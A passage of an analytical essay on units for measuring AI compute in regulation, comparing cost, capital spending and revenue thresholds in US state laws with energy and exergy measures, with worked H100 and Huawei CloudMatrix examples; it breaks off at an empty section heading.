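SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act avoided much of this by using market prices instead of the company's own costs. But they let the developer assess the average market price, and cloud prices depend on the chip, the length of the contract and the size of the customer. New York's published prices may also be well above what a large customer pays.

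Even at an agreed price, a developer can lower the total by omitting some costs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than \$6 million, excluding the training of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. The paper proposes requiring developers to count everything a project spends on computing and data, including discarded training runs, and to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. New York's original rule required much less, since it counted only the final run.

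Developers can also trade money against computing. Generating training data with a model costs less than paying people to write it, but takes a lot of computing. For this reason Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. The Illinois bill sets its thresholds this way, but it also shields developers of frontier models from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they publish safety plans and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer just below both thresholds might therefore want to cross one, and overpaying an affiliate for chip time could be an easy way to do it.

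### What capital spending buys

Data centre construction costs differ between countries, even excluding chips. ChinaTalk puts them at \$8 million to \$12 million per megawatt in the United States and \$5.5 million to \$6.5 million in China, where labour is cheaper and building is quicker. At its working figures of \$10 million and \$6 million per megawatt, \$1 billion pays for a 100-megawatt building in the United States or a 167-megawatt one in China.

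Hardware reverses the comparison. ChinaTalk estimates what a 400-megawatt site could hold if filled with American GB200 racks, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, or H200 servers, which the US government had recently decided to let Nvidia sell to China.

| 400-megawatt site | Construction | AI hardware | Training speed (petaFLOP/s) | PetaFLOP/s per \$1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GB200 | \$4.0 billion | \$5.6 billion | 250,000 | 26 |
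| China, CloudMatrix 384 | \$2.4 billion | \$4.2 billion | 130,000 | 20 |
| China, H200 | \$2.4 billion | \$13.8 billion | 226,000 | 14 |

*The last column divides ChinaTalk's estimated speed by construction and hardware costs together.*

By ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese site using H200s would get about half as much computing per dollar as an American one, although ChinaTalk concludes that the amounts would be similar. The figures do support its other conclusion, that the two sites would be close in total speed. A regulator who compared the sites by capital spending would rank the Chinese one far ahead, although it is slightly slower.

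The estimates also assume that the owner can buy the chips. Huawei depends on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory, so it may not be able to fill many such sites at any price. Many Chinese data centres are idle, partly for lack of advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk, but the money spent on them still counts as investment. ChinaTalk also reports that Tencent cut its capital spending by a quarter in one year because of the chip shortage.

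Capital spending can also be a misleading measure of which company uses the compute. If a developer rents chips from another company, the investment appears in the owner's accounts, and the developer may show almost none.

### Revenue and the ability to pay

The state laws enacted so far do not measure the cost of training. Among developers above the operations threshold, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded \$500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

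California's revenue test is meant to select "well-resourced" developers. The bill set the threshold at \$100 million until legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York then followed California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 version and replaces its \$100 million compute-cost test for developers with the \$500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that fewer developers now count as large.

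Illinois adopted the same revenue threshold in a separate act from the liability bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Governor Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, and it is the first US law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes the threshold as a way to catch only the largest companies.

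Revenue makes sense as a test for duties like these because a company with \$500 million in sales can pay for an audit. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme.

Revenue is a poor measure of compute. Under California's SB 53, a company that earns \$600 million from advertising and trains one model just above $10^{26}$ operations counts as large, but a start-up with few customers does not, even if it uses investors' money to train a model with ten times as many operations. The investors' revenue counts only if they control the start-up or share a parent company with it. A fast-growing company also counts as large only after a delay, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. In the act itself, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then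 be needed.

### How money does on the six tests

Money has some advantages over physical units. Accountants already record revenue and investment, and auditors check them for reasons unrelated to AI. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, it may not know how much computing they took, but it will have an invoice for them. Casper and colleagues make this point in favour of cost thresholds.

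A price can also cover inputs that an operation count leaves out, such as memory, networking, electricity and staff. It reflects scarcity too, which would matter for a tax or for rationing. An hour on an H100, for instance, costs more during a shortage. But money can't replace a unit of quantity. A futures contract on compute, for example, has to state how much computing the buyer will get for the price.

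| Test | Cost of a training run | Capital spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up across sites | yes | yes | yes |
| Compares unlike hardware | roughly, within one market | roughly, within one market | no |
| Keeps its meaning over time | no | no | only as a measure of wealth |
| An outsider can measure it | only with access to records | partly | yes, where accounts are audited |
| Resists manipulation | poorly | partly | fairly well |
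| Tracks what the rule cares about | ability to pay, and risk loosely | scale of investment | ability to pay |

Money fully passes the first test, although a total that mixes several years or currencies is a poor guide to how much computing it bought. Money is arguably better than FLOP/s for comparing different kinds of hardware, because buyers consider memory and networking when deciding what to pay for a chip. Export controls weaken that advantage by splitting the market.

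Revenue is the easiest to measure and the hardest to manipulate, because a company cannot easily lower it without earning less. These advantages come from measuring the company instead of its computing, which is why California, New York and Illinois still rely on an operation count to decide which developers are in scope.

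## How much computing does a unit of energy buy?

A kilowatt-hour is the same quantity in every country and every year, unlike a dollar's worth of computing. But the number of operations a site performs per kilowatt-hour depends on its building, its chips and how heavily the chips are used. Anyone who knows these things can convert an electricity reading into an operation count.

### From the meter to the operation count

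Dividing the metered energy $E$ by the PUE leaves the part that reaches the computing equipment. Dividing again by $p$, the power that the equipment draws per chip, gives the total running time of all the chips in chip-seconds. Multiplying that by a chip's peak rate $H$ gives the most operations the chips could have performed, and multiplying by the utilisation $U$ gives the number they did perform:

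$$C = \frac{E}{\text{PUE}} \times \frac{H}{p} \times U$$

The power $p$ includes the chip's share of the power used by the server's processors, memory and fans, and by the cluster's switches and storage. The fraction $H/p$ is the peak number of operations per joule used by the computing equipment, which engineers often write as the equivalent FLOP/s per watt. This calculation is the European Commission's hardware method, except that it derives the chip time from the energy.

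### A 100-megawatt site running for 100 days

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts continuously for 100 days to train a model on H100s at 16 bits. The site has a PUE of 1.25, and its computing equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Each chip has a peak rate of 990 trillion FLOP/s and runs at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy entering the site | 100 MW × 2,400 hours | 240 GWh |
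| Energy reaching the equipment | 240 GWh ÷ 1.25 | 192 GWh |
| Chips this can power | 80 MW ÷ 1.4 kW | about 57,000 |
| Peak operations per joule | $990 \times 10^{12} \div 1{,}400$ | $0.71 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Operations at the peak rate | 192 GWh × $0.71 \times 10^{12}$ per joule | $4.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Operations performed | 40% of the peak | $2.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |

*A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours, or $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ joules.*

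On these assumptions, the $10^{26}$ operations in the Californian and New York laws take about 123 GWh, or 51 days at this site. The EU's $10^{25}$ takes about 12 GWh, or five days.

The H100 chip alone has a peak of 1.4 trillion operations per joule. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from the research group Epoch AI, also gives this figure. Including the energy used by the rest of the computing equipment halves it to 0.71 trillion, including the building's energy use lowers it to 0.57 trillion, and 40 per cent utilisation reduces it to 0.23 trillion. An official who divided a site's energy by the chip's rated power alone, and assumed that the chip always ran at its peak, would overstate the operations about sixfold.

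### Which assumption matters most

The PUE of 1.25 is reasonable for a large new site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, though these are ratios of peak power, not of energy over a year. For the 99 AI data centres in its database, Epoch AI estimates 15.7 gigawatts for the computing equipment and 20.4 gigawatts for the whole sites, a ratio of 1.3. Google's PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025, and the industry average is 1.52.

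The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is also close to other estimates. The eight-chip server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for the rest of the cluster, which brings it to 1.45. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip for the whole site, or 1.2 after dividing by a PUE of 1.25. ChinaTalk's model site has 360 megawatts for hardware, enough for just under 30,000 eight-chip H200 servers, which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

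Utilisation is harder to estimate. Pilz and colleagues also assume 40 per cent when calculating the size of the machine a training run needs, but Erben and colleagues put the typical range at 20 to 60 per cent. The numerical precision is uncertain too. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would double the H100's peak rate.

| Assumption changed | Range | Energy for $10^{26}$ FLOP |
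|---|---|---|
| None | | 123 GWh |
| Equipment power per chip | 1.2 to 1.5 kW | 105 to 132 GWh |
| PUE | 1.09 to 1.52 | 107 to 149 GWh |
| Utilisation | 60% to 20% | 82 to 246 GWh |
| Precision | 8 bits instead of 16 | 61 GWh |

Utilisation affects the energy estimate most, followed by precision, and these are also the two factors that outsiders are least able to observe. If all the assumptions raise the estimate together or lower it together, it ranges from about 31 to 320 GWh, a factor of ten, for the same number of operations on the same make of chip.

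The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of utilisation because it assumes that a chip draws the same power however little arithmetic it does. A chip actually draws less power when it does less arithmetic, though it still draws some when idle.

Actual power also differs from rated power. Latif and colleagues measured 7.92 kilowatts for a server during training. Adding 14 per cent for the rest of the cluster gives 1.13 kilowatts per chip instead of 1.4, and at that power $10^{26}$ operations take about 99 GWh. Estimates that start from a meter reading should use the 1.13-kilowatt figure, since the meter records what the equipment actually drew.

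Someone who knows only a site's capacity in megawatts can overestimate how much energy it uses. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres draw on average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, a site with a 100-megawatt connection would use 144 to 192 GWh in 100 days, compared with 240 GWh in the example.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Estimates of the global stock of AI chips allow a rough check on the example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counted by peak 8-bit rate, and the power of the chips alone at more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running. It estimates that running all the chips sold by then at full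 load, including servers, networks and cooling, would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

Thirty gigawatts for 20 million H100-equivalents is 1.5 kilowatts each. An H100 in the example takes 1.75 kilowatts of site power (1.4 × 1.25). The world average should be lower because much of the stock is newer chips that do more computing per watt, so the two figures are consistent.

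However, this agreement is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI estimated the 30 gigawatts, rather than metering it, by multiplying each chip's maximum rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else on the site. The example uses the same ratio, since 1.75 kilowatts is 2.5 times the H100's 700 watts. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the ratio at roughly two. The agreement shows that the example's assumptions are ordinary, but it would not reveal an error common to both estimates.

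Reports of these estimates can also easily omit what a figure covers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the hardware "requires over 10 gigawatts", without mentioning that this excluded the servers and buildings. The figure therefore covers less than half of the load that a power grid would have to supply.

### How fast the exchange rate moves

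Newer chips do more arithmetic per joule, so a given number of operations takes less energy. Pilz and colleagues measured the trend in 57 AI supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit rate by the power requirement of its whole site. This ratio rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. At that pace, the same computing takes about 25 per cent less energy each year.

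Nearly all of the gain came from the chips. Buildings contributed less than 5 per cent a year, since their PUE was already close to the ideal of 1. Efficiency therefore jumps when a new chip arrives and changes little in between. The gains did not reduce total consumption, because operators used them to compute more, and the power requirements of the leading systems still doubled every year.

The figure is based on peak performance, while real efficiency depends on utilisation and actual power draw. Many of the power figures are also estimates based on the number and type of chips. Comparing only the leading systems of 2019 and 2025 gives a much slower trend. Colossus in 2025 had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the 2019 leader, but required about 23 times the power, so efficiency improved by only about 15 per cent a year. Summit was unusually far ahead of its time, so the result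 for all 57 systems is the better guide, but the estimated trend depends heavily on which machines are compared.

Other data suggest similar rates.

| What the trend covers | Improvement in operations per joule, per year |
|---|---|
| GPUs for machine learning, 32 bits, older Epoch AI analysis | 26% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025, Pilz and colleagues | 34% |
| Leading AI chips, Epoch AI in 2024 | 40% |
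| Record data centres since mid-2024 | about 43% |

The first row converts Epoch AI's doubling time of 3.0 years. The last row combines two newer trends. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, which implies that computing per watt has grown about 43 per cent a year. This figure is approximate because the two records may belong to different sites.

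If efficiency keeps rising by 34 per cent a year, the energy needed for $10^{26}$ operations will fall from 123 GWh to about 28 GWh in five years, or to roughly 20 to 40 GWh across the confidence interval. A legal limit in kilowatt-hours would therefore allow more computing each year unless someone kept lowering it.

The amount of computing a dollar buys grows at almost the same rate as the amount done per joule. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an Epoch AI finding that FLOP/s per dollar doubles about every 2.46 years, or 33 per cent a year. So over the long run, energy is no more stable than money as a measure of compute. It is more stable at an individual site, where operations per joule stay roughly the same until the owner installs different hardware, even if rents change.

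### One Huawei system in five units

Huawei built the CloudMatrix 384 as a Chinese competitor to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each of its Ascend 910C chips has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei connects 384 of them where Nvidia connects 72. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the two systems' speed, memory and power. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) gives Nvidia's peak rate, and ChinaTalk gives the prices and approximate power draw.

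| Unit | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 145 kW | about 600 kW | 4.1 |
| Memory capacity | | | 3.6 |
| Price | \$2.6 million | \$8 million | 3.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | | | 2.1 |
| Peak rate at 16 bits, dense | 180 petaFLOP/s | 300 petaFLOP/s | 1.7 |

One CloudMatrix is therefore worth 1.7 Nvidia systems in a ledger of operations per second, about three in a ledger of dollars and about four in a ledger of watts. It also uses about 2.5 times as much power for each operation. (Patel and colleagues give 2.5 in their text and 2.6 in their subtitle, and Tom's Hardware has 2.3.)

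The ratio of the two systems' operation rates also depends on the number format. Nvidia's GB200 system can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which ChinaTalk estimates nearly doubles its speed at answering requests, but Huawei's CloudMatrix cannot. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rate for its chip, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit rate. If that is right and each system runs in its fastest format, the CloudMatrix performs only about 0.8 times as many operations per second as the GB200.

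The comparison reverses when both companies have the same amount of power. ChinaTalk's 400-megawatt site could hold 2,154 Nvidia systems or 520 Huawei systems. At peak rates, the Nvidia site would be about 2.5 times as fast as the Huawei site. By ChinaTalk's estimates of actual training speed, it would be 1.9 times as fast, because those estimates imply that Nvidia's systems reach a smaller share of their peak than Huawei's do.

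With the H100 example's other assumptions unchanged, $10^{26}$ operations would take about 80 GWh on GB200 systems and 198 GWh on CloudMatrix systems. This difference is about as large as that between good and mediocre utilisation on a single type of chip.

### The physical minimum

Physics does set a minimum energy for one part of computing, and it might seem to offer an exchange rate that doesn't depend on anyone's hardware. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

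$$E_{min} = k_B \, T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit.

An H100 at its peak 16-bit rate uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation, enough in principle to erase about 250 million bits. If every operation erased only the 16 bits of one number, $10^{26}$ operations would need at least 1.3 kilowatt-hours. The site in the example uses about 100 million times as much.

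Landauer's limit doesn't give a fixed conversion between energy and operations, first because the assumption of 16 bits is arbitrary. The formula applies to erased bits, and no fixed number of erased bits corresponds to a floating-point operation. A multiplication circuit produces and discards many intermediate bits, and the number depends on its design. In theory, engineers could also build reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards and so need not erase anything during the calculation. The formula would then set no minimum energy for the arithmetic.

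The limit is also no use for estimating the efficiency of present hardware, which uses far more energy than the minimum. On the 16-bit assumption, the H100 uses about 15 million times the minimum, and chips improving by 40 per cent a year would need about fifty years to close that gap. A GB200 and a CloudMatrix differ in operations per joule by a factor of 2.5 because their makers built them differently. A regulator who wants to convert joules into operations therefore has to look up or measure the efficiency of the specific hardware.

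### Does an energy unit reward waste?

The main objection to measuring compute by energy is that energy is an input to computing. A company that trains a model on CloudMatrix systems would report two and a half times as much "compute" as a competitor that performs the same operations on GB200s. A company that halved its utilisation through bad engineering would report up to twice as much as before for the same work. Raw energy is worse than FLOP for comparing different kinds of hardware, which is one of the basic tests for a common unit.

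Defenders of energy as a measure can answer that power is the scarce input, so it determines how much computing anyone can do. CSIS proposes a rule of thumb, "Watt's Law", under which AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. It cites ASML's 2024 statement to investors that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability". ASML sells chipmaking machines, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize chips instead.

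*Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) puts the idea into a formula for the number of tokens a data centre can generate per second:

$$\dot{Q} = \min\left(\frac{K}{c}, \; \frac{P}{e}\right) \times U$$

$K$ is the number of operations per second that the hardware can deliver in practice, and $c$ is the number needed per token. $P$ is the power that reaches the equipment, and $e$ is the energy needed per token. The smaller of the two fractions sets the limit, because chips and electricity can't replace each other in the short run. $U$ is the share of this limit that demand and scheduling allow the site to use. (It differs from the utilisation in the earlier formula, since $K$ already allows for time that chips spend waiting for memory.)

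The limit on computing at the 100-megawatt site can shift from chips to power. The site has 80 megawatts for equipment, enough for its 57,000 chips at their rated 1.4 kilowatts each. If the chips draw only 1.13 kilowatts each in training, they use about 65 megawatts, and the other 15 megawatts go unused until the owner buys more chips. With about 71,000 chips, the site would use all its power and could compute more only with a larger connection or more efficient hardware. Energy use is a good guide to a site's output when power is the limit, but a poor one when the number of chips is.

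*Position* proposes its formula for research papers and benchmarks, not for regulation, and offers it as a theoretical framework without testing it empirically. It also warns that the answer can depend on how $K$ is measured. The same H100s can appear short of power if $K$ is their peak rate and short of computing speed if $K$ is the rate they achieve. The paper's table of reference values gives the H100's sparse 16-bit rate instead of the dense one.

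Evidence on whether power is scarce is mixed. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that AI companies have struggled to get grid connections, but expects US supply to keep up with demand because energy is cheap compared with hardware. The example supports his point about cost. An hour of H100 time uses about 1.75 kilowatt-hours at the meter, which costs 26 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a seventh of the \$1.80 rent that Heim and Koessler assumed. A company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for gas turbines too, and xAI used them to get a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days.

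The claim looks wrong in China. Patel and colleagues write that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the US grid has in total, and that its AI companies run short of chips long before power. That is why Huawei could design a system that uses so much power. An energy unit would therefore be least informative about China, the country whose computing American officials most want to measure.

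The other part of the defence, that power is the visible input, is stronger. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed its total computing capacity in gigawatts, reporting 0.2 for the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Outsiders also usually learn a site's power first. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimates from them how much power the equipment uses, and then works out the number of chips. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought. It reckons that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimate of operations per second builds on the power estimate, so it adds uncertainty about the chips to the uncertainty about the power.

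Operation counts, like energy, measure an input, though less crudely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Measuring capacity in FLOP/s would have left out nearly half of that growth, just as measuring it in watts leaves out the gains from better chips.

The objection is also partly answered if the operator reports its hardware along with its energy use. The ratio $H/p$ comes from published ratings and accounts for most of the gap in computing between a Huawei site and an Nvidia site that use the same amount of electricity. Utilisation does not appear on any data sheet, so a regulator would need the operator's own records to determine it.

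## Does the quality of the energy matter?

Reporting the hardware along with the energy accounts for differences between chips, but energy also differs in quality. A kilowatt-hour of electricity can drive a motor, run a computer or heat a room, while a kilowatt-hour of heat in lukewarm water can do little except warm something cooler. Engineers measure this difference using exergy, the part of the energy that could do work in given surroundings. Weighting energy by its exergy might therefore seem to improve on plain kilowatt-hours as a measure of compute.

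### Where the exergy factor comes from

Suppose an engine takes heat $Q$ from a hot source at temperature $T$. It turns part of the heat into work $W$, for example by driving a shaft, and releases the rest, $Q_0$, to its surroundings at temperature $T_0$. Energy is conserved, so $W = Q - Q_0$. If this were the only constraint, the engine could turn all the heat into work.

The second law of thermodynamics rules this out. Total entropy can never fall, and heat carries entropy equal to its amount divided by its temperature in kelvins. The hot object loses $Q/T$ of entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means $Q_0/T_0 \geq Q/T$. The engine therefore has to release at least $Q \times T_0/T$, and the most work it can do is

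$$W_{max} = Q \left(1 - \frac{T_0}{T}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the exergy factor of heat. When the surroundings are at 20°C (293 kelvins), heat at 80°C (353 kelvins) has a factor of $1 - 293/353 = 0.17$. Electricity can in principle turn entirely into work, so its factor is about 1. *Quantity and Quality* (DiMurro, 2026) also gives factors for fuels.

| Form of energy | Exergy per kilowatt-hour |
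|---|---|
| Electricity | about 1.00 kWh |
| Methane | 0.93 kWh |
| Hydrogen | 0.83 kWh |
| Heat at 150°C | 0.31 kWh |
| Heat at 80°C | 0.17 kWh |
| Heat at 40°C | 0.06 kWh |

*Surroundings at 20°C. The fuel figures use the higher heating value, which includes the heat released when steam in the exhaust condenses.*

The factor depends on the temperature of the surroundings as well as the temperature of the heat. Water at 40°C has a factor of 0.13 on a 0°C day, 0.06 on a 20°C day and 0.03 on a 30°C day. A regulator would have to fix a reference temperature, or identical sites in Finland and Singapore would report different amounts of exergy.

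### A proposal to report two numbers

In his May 2026 preprint, independent researcher Christopher DiMurro proposes that everyone who reports a quantity of energy should put its exergy factor beside it, for example "100 megawatt-hours of heat, factor 0.170". His proposal is meant for plant operators, utilities, investors and regulators, and it covers energy systems in general, such as heat networks, fuels and storage. Using the factor to count compute extends his idea.

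The two numbers stay separate, so existing meter readings don't change. A reporter can take the factor from a standard table, calculate it from a site's temperatures, or commission a full engineering audit, but must state which method they used. If nobody has worked out a factor, DiMurro wants the field left empty, because assuming a factor of 1 would treat the heat in warm water as equal in quality to electricity.

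In one of his examples, the second number could change a decision. One project recovers 1,000 megawatt-hours of barely warm heat with a factor of 0.04, and another recovers 300 megawatt-hours at 150°C. The first recovers over three times as much energy, but the second recovers more than twice as much exergy (92 megawatt-hours against 40).

DiMurro tested the calculation on public data from four district-heating substations, covering 51,592 fifteen-minute intervals in the winter of 2024–25. The average factor was 0.216 when he took the outdoor temperature as the surroundings and 0.173 when he fixed them at 20°C. The factor fell to 0.106 when he measured the heat against the temperature of the water returning from customers. The heat was the same each time, so a company free to choose its method could double the exergy it reported. He would therefore require anyone reporting exergy to declare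 the reference temperature, the measurement boundary and the method.

### A data centre as an electric heater

Like an electric heater, a server turns practically all its electricity into heat. According to DiMurro, a heater that delivers heat at 40°C is about 99 per cent efficient by energy but about 6 per cent by exergy.

The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example used 240 GWh of electricity in 100 days. Suppose its owner sells half the resulting heat to a district heating network.

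| 120 GWh of heat, sold as | Share of the site's energy | Exergy | Share of the site's exergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat at a constant 80°C | 50% | 20.4 GWh | 8.5% |
| Heat at a constant 40°C | 50% | 7.7 GWh | 3.2% |
| Water that cools from 40°C to 30°C | 50% | 5.8 GWh | 2.4% |

The last row is the most realistic for warm water, because water cools as it gives up its heat. The exergy factor in that row is $1 - T_0 \ln(T_s/T_r)/(T_s - T_r)$, where $T_s$ is the water's supply temperature and $T_r$ is its return temperature.

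Using exergy would limit a possible loophole. If a rule let operators deduct the heat they sell, this operator could halve its reported energy without switching off any chips. Measured as exergy, the deduction would be about 3 per cent. A compute report should allow no deduction, since the chips do the same work whether or not the operator sells the heat, but an environmental report might reasonably allow one.

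Heat with a low factor can still be useful. Water at 40°C suits a building with underfloor heating, and using electricity for that job would waste most of the electricity's exergy. If the network needs 80°C, the factors also give the least electricity a heat pump could use to raise the temperature, which is about 0.11 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of heat delivered, though real heat pumps need more.

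Exergy can also reveal losses in a cooling system that don't show up in an energy balance. If air at 40°C leaks into an equal amount of supply air at 20°C, the mixture is at 30°C and contains all the original heat, but about half the exergy is gone. *Development and Experimental Validation of an Exergy-Based Computational Tool* (Shah, Carey and colleagues, 2004) applied exergy to managing heat in data centres.

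Exergy weighting does little to make a site that burns its own fuel comparable with one on the grid. Suppose the 100-megawatt site made its own electricity in gas turbines that were 40 per cent efficient, a figure chosen for illustration. It would burn 600 GWh of gas to get its 240 GWh. Exergy weighting reduces the 600 only to 558, while the same site on the grid would record 240, because the generating losses occur at power stations outside its meter. A regulator would fix this by counting electricity at the servers in both cases. Exergy does help to decide which waste heat to recover, since turbine exhaust at 150°C has about five times as much exergy per kilowatt-hour as the warm water from the servers.

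### Why exergy cannot rank chips

Almost all the energy that enters a chip is electricity, which has an exergy factor of 1, so the chip's exergy intake nearly equals its energy intake. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about two and a half times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's GB200 system, and the ratio is the same for exergy. An idle server also takes in exergy while computing nothing. The objection that measuring compute by energy rewards waste therefore applies equally to exergy.

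Potapov's preprint *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (2026) supports this, with a qualification. He follows electricity through the chip, its coolant and the building, and counts all the power entering the chip as exergy, but only a fraction $1 - T_0/T$ of the heat. In his example, a projected future chip runs at about 72°C in surroundings of 20°C. About 15 per cent of the exergy survives in the heat leaving the chip, and the chip destroys the rest. The split depends on the temperature and would be the same if the computation were useless.

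However, exergy per operation does vary with how well a chip runs. In Potapov's model, a chip is most efficient at a clock speed of 2.36 gigahertz and would overheat uncontrollably at 16.1 gigahertz.

| For each clock cycle and square millimetre of chip | 2.36 GHz | 16.1 GHz | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used in the chip | 5.96 nanojoules | 22.8 nanojoules | 3.8 |
| Multiplier for cooling and other losses | 1.20 | 2.10 | 1.75 |
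| Exergy destroyed | 7.13 nanojoules | 47.88 nanojoules | 6.7 |

Exergy separates good operation from bad here because the two already differ in energy use. In bad operation, the chip uses more electricity per cycle, and the cooling then needs more too. A site's ordinary electricity meter would record both increases. The figures come from a model with projected inputs, and Potapov did not measure any hardware.

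Heat quality can even be misleading. In the same model, the chip exceeds 500 kelvins near its overheating limit. Heat at that temperature has a factor above 0.4, so a chip that computes very badly would give off the highest-quality heat.

### Joules over a machine's whole life

Engineers at Hewlett-Packard had proposed exergy as a common measure for information technology years earlier, for a different purpose. In *How IT can better manage energy in a time of dwindling resources*, Chandrakant Patel (2009) called for a single metric, in joules of exergy, covering a product's whole life cycle. He called this "a New Global Currency" in the subtitle of his 2012 talk *Joules of Available Energy*, although he proposed it as a measure for comparing environmental impacts.

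Bash, Hogade and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainability*, extend the idea to every resource a product needs. They would count water, for instance, by the exergy needed to treat and distribute it. They cite an estimate that a laptop used six hours a day for three years accounts for 9 billion joules of exergy, equivalent to about 200 litres of diesel. A laptop drawing 30 watts would use about 0.7 billion joules of electricity in that time, so if the estimate is right, most of the exergy went into other things, such as making the laptop and generating the electricity.

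This wider boundary matters for AI hardware because a data centre's meter does not record the energy used to make its chips. *Lifetime exergy consumption of enterprise servers* (Hannemann, Carey and colleagues, 2010) models the exergy consumed by servers' raw materials, manufacture, transport, operation and disposal. An owner could use such figures to decide when to replace old machines. Bash and colleagues divide the exergy the old machine would use if it kept running by the exergy needed to make and run the new one. If an old server would use 100 units over its remaining years and a new one would take 30 to make and 50 to do the same work, the ratio is 1.25 and replacement saves exergy.

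Lifetime exergy could therefore distinguish two chips that draw equal power. But it would be higher for the chip that took more resources to make, regardless of how much either chip can compute.

### Energy certificates

Proposals to keep accounts in energy go back at least to the Great Depression, when a movement called Technocracy wanted engineers and scientists to govern North America. One of its organisers was M. King Hubbert, a young Columbia University faculty member who later became known for forecasting oil production. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Hubbert Curve* (McCabe, 2003), Hubbert also wrote the movement's textbook. That book, Technocracy Incorporated's *Technocracy Study Course*, includes energy certificates in its design for a new society.

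*The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) explains how the certificates would work. The authorities would measure all the energy the continent converted over a little more than a year. They would subtract what industry, maintenance and public services needed, then divide the rest equally among everyone over 25, with a separate allowance for younger people. The price of each article would be the energy used to produce it. In Fezer's example, a man with 13,090 units buys a pair of shoes for 23 and has 13,067 left.

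Nobody could save, lend or give away a certificate, and it would expire at the end of the period. The unit was therefore meant for accounting and rationing, without the other functions of money. A regulator that gave each developer a yearly energy allowance and banned trading would run a similar scheme.

Fezer admitted that certificates would not work in a society "operating under scarcity conditions". This seriously limits their use for computing, because advanced chips are scarce. If chip time were priced only by the energy it used, a kilowatt-hour would cost the same on an Nvidia system as on a Huawei system, but the Nvidia system would perform far more operations with it. Every customer would ask for the Nvidia system, and the energy price would not determine who got it.

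### Weighting energy by what it took to make

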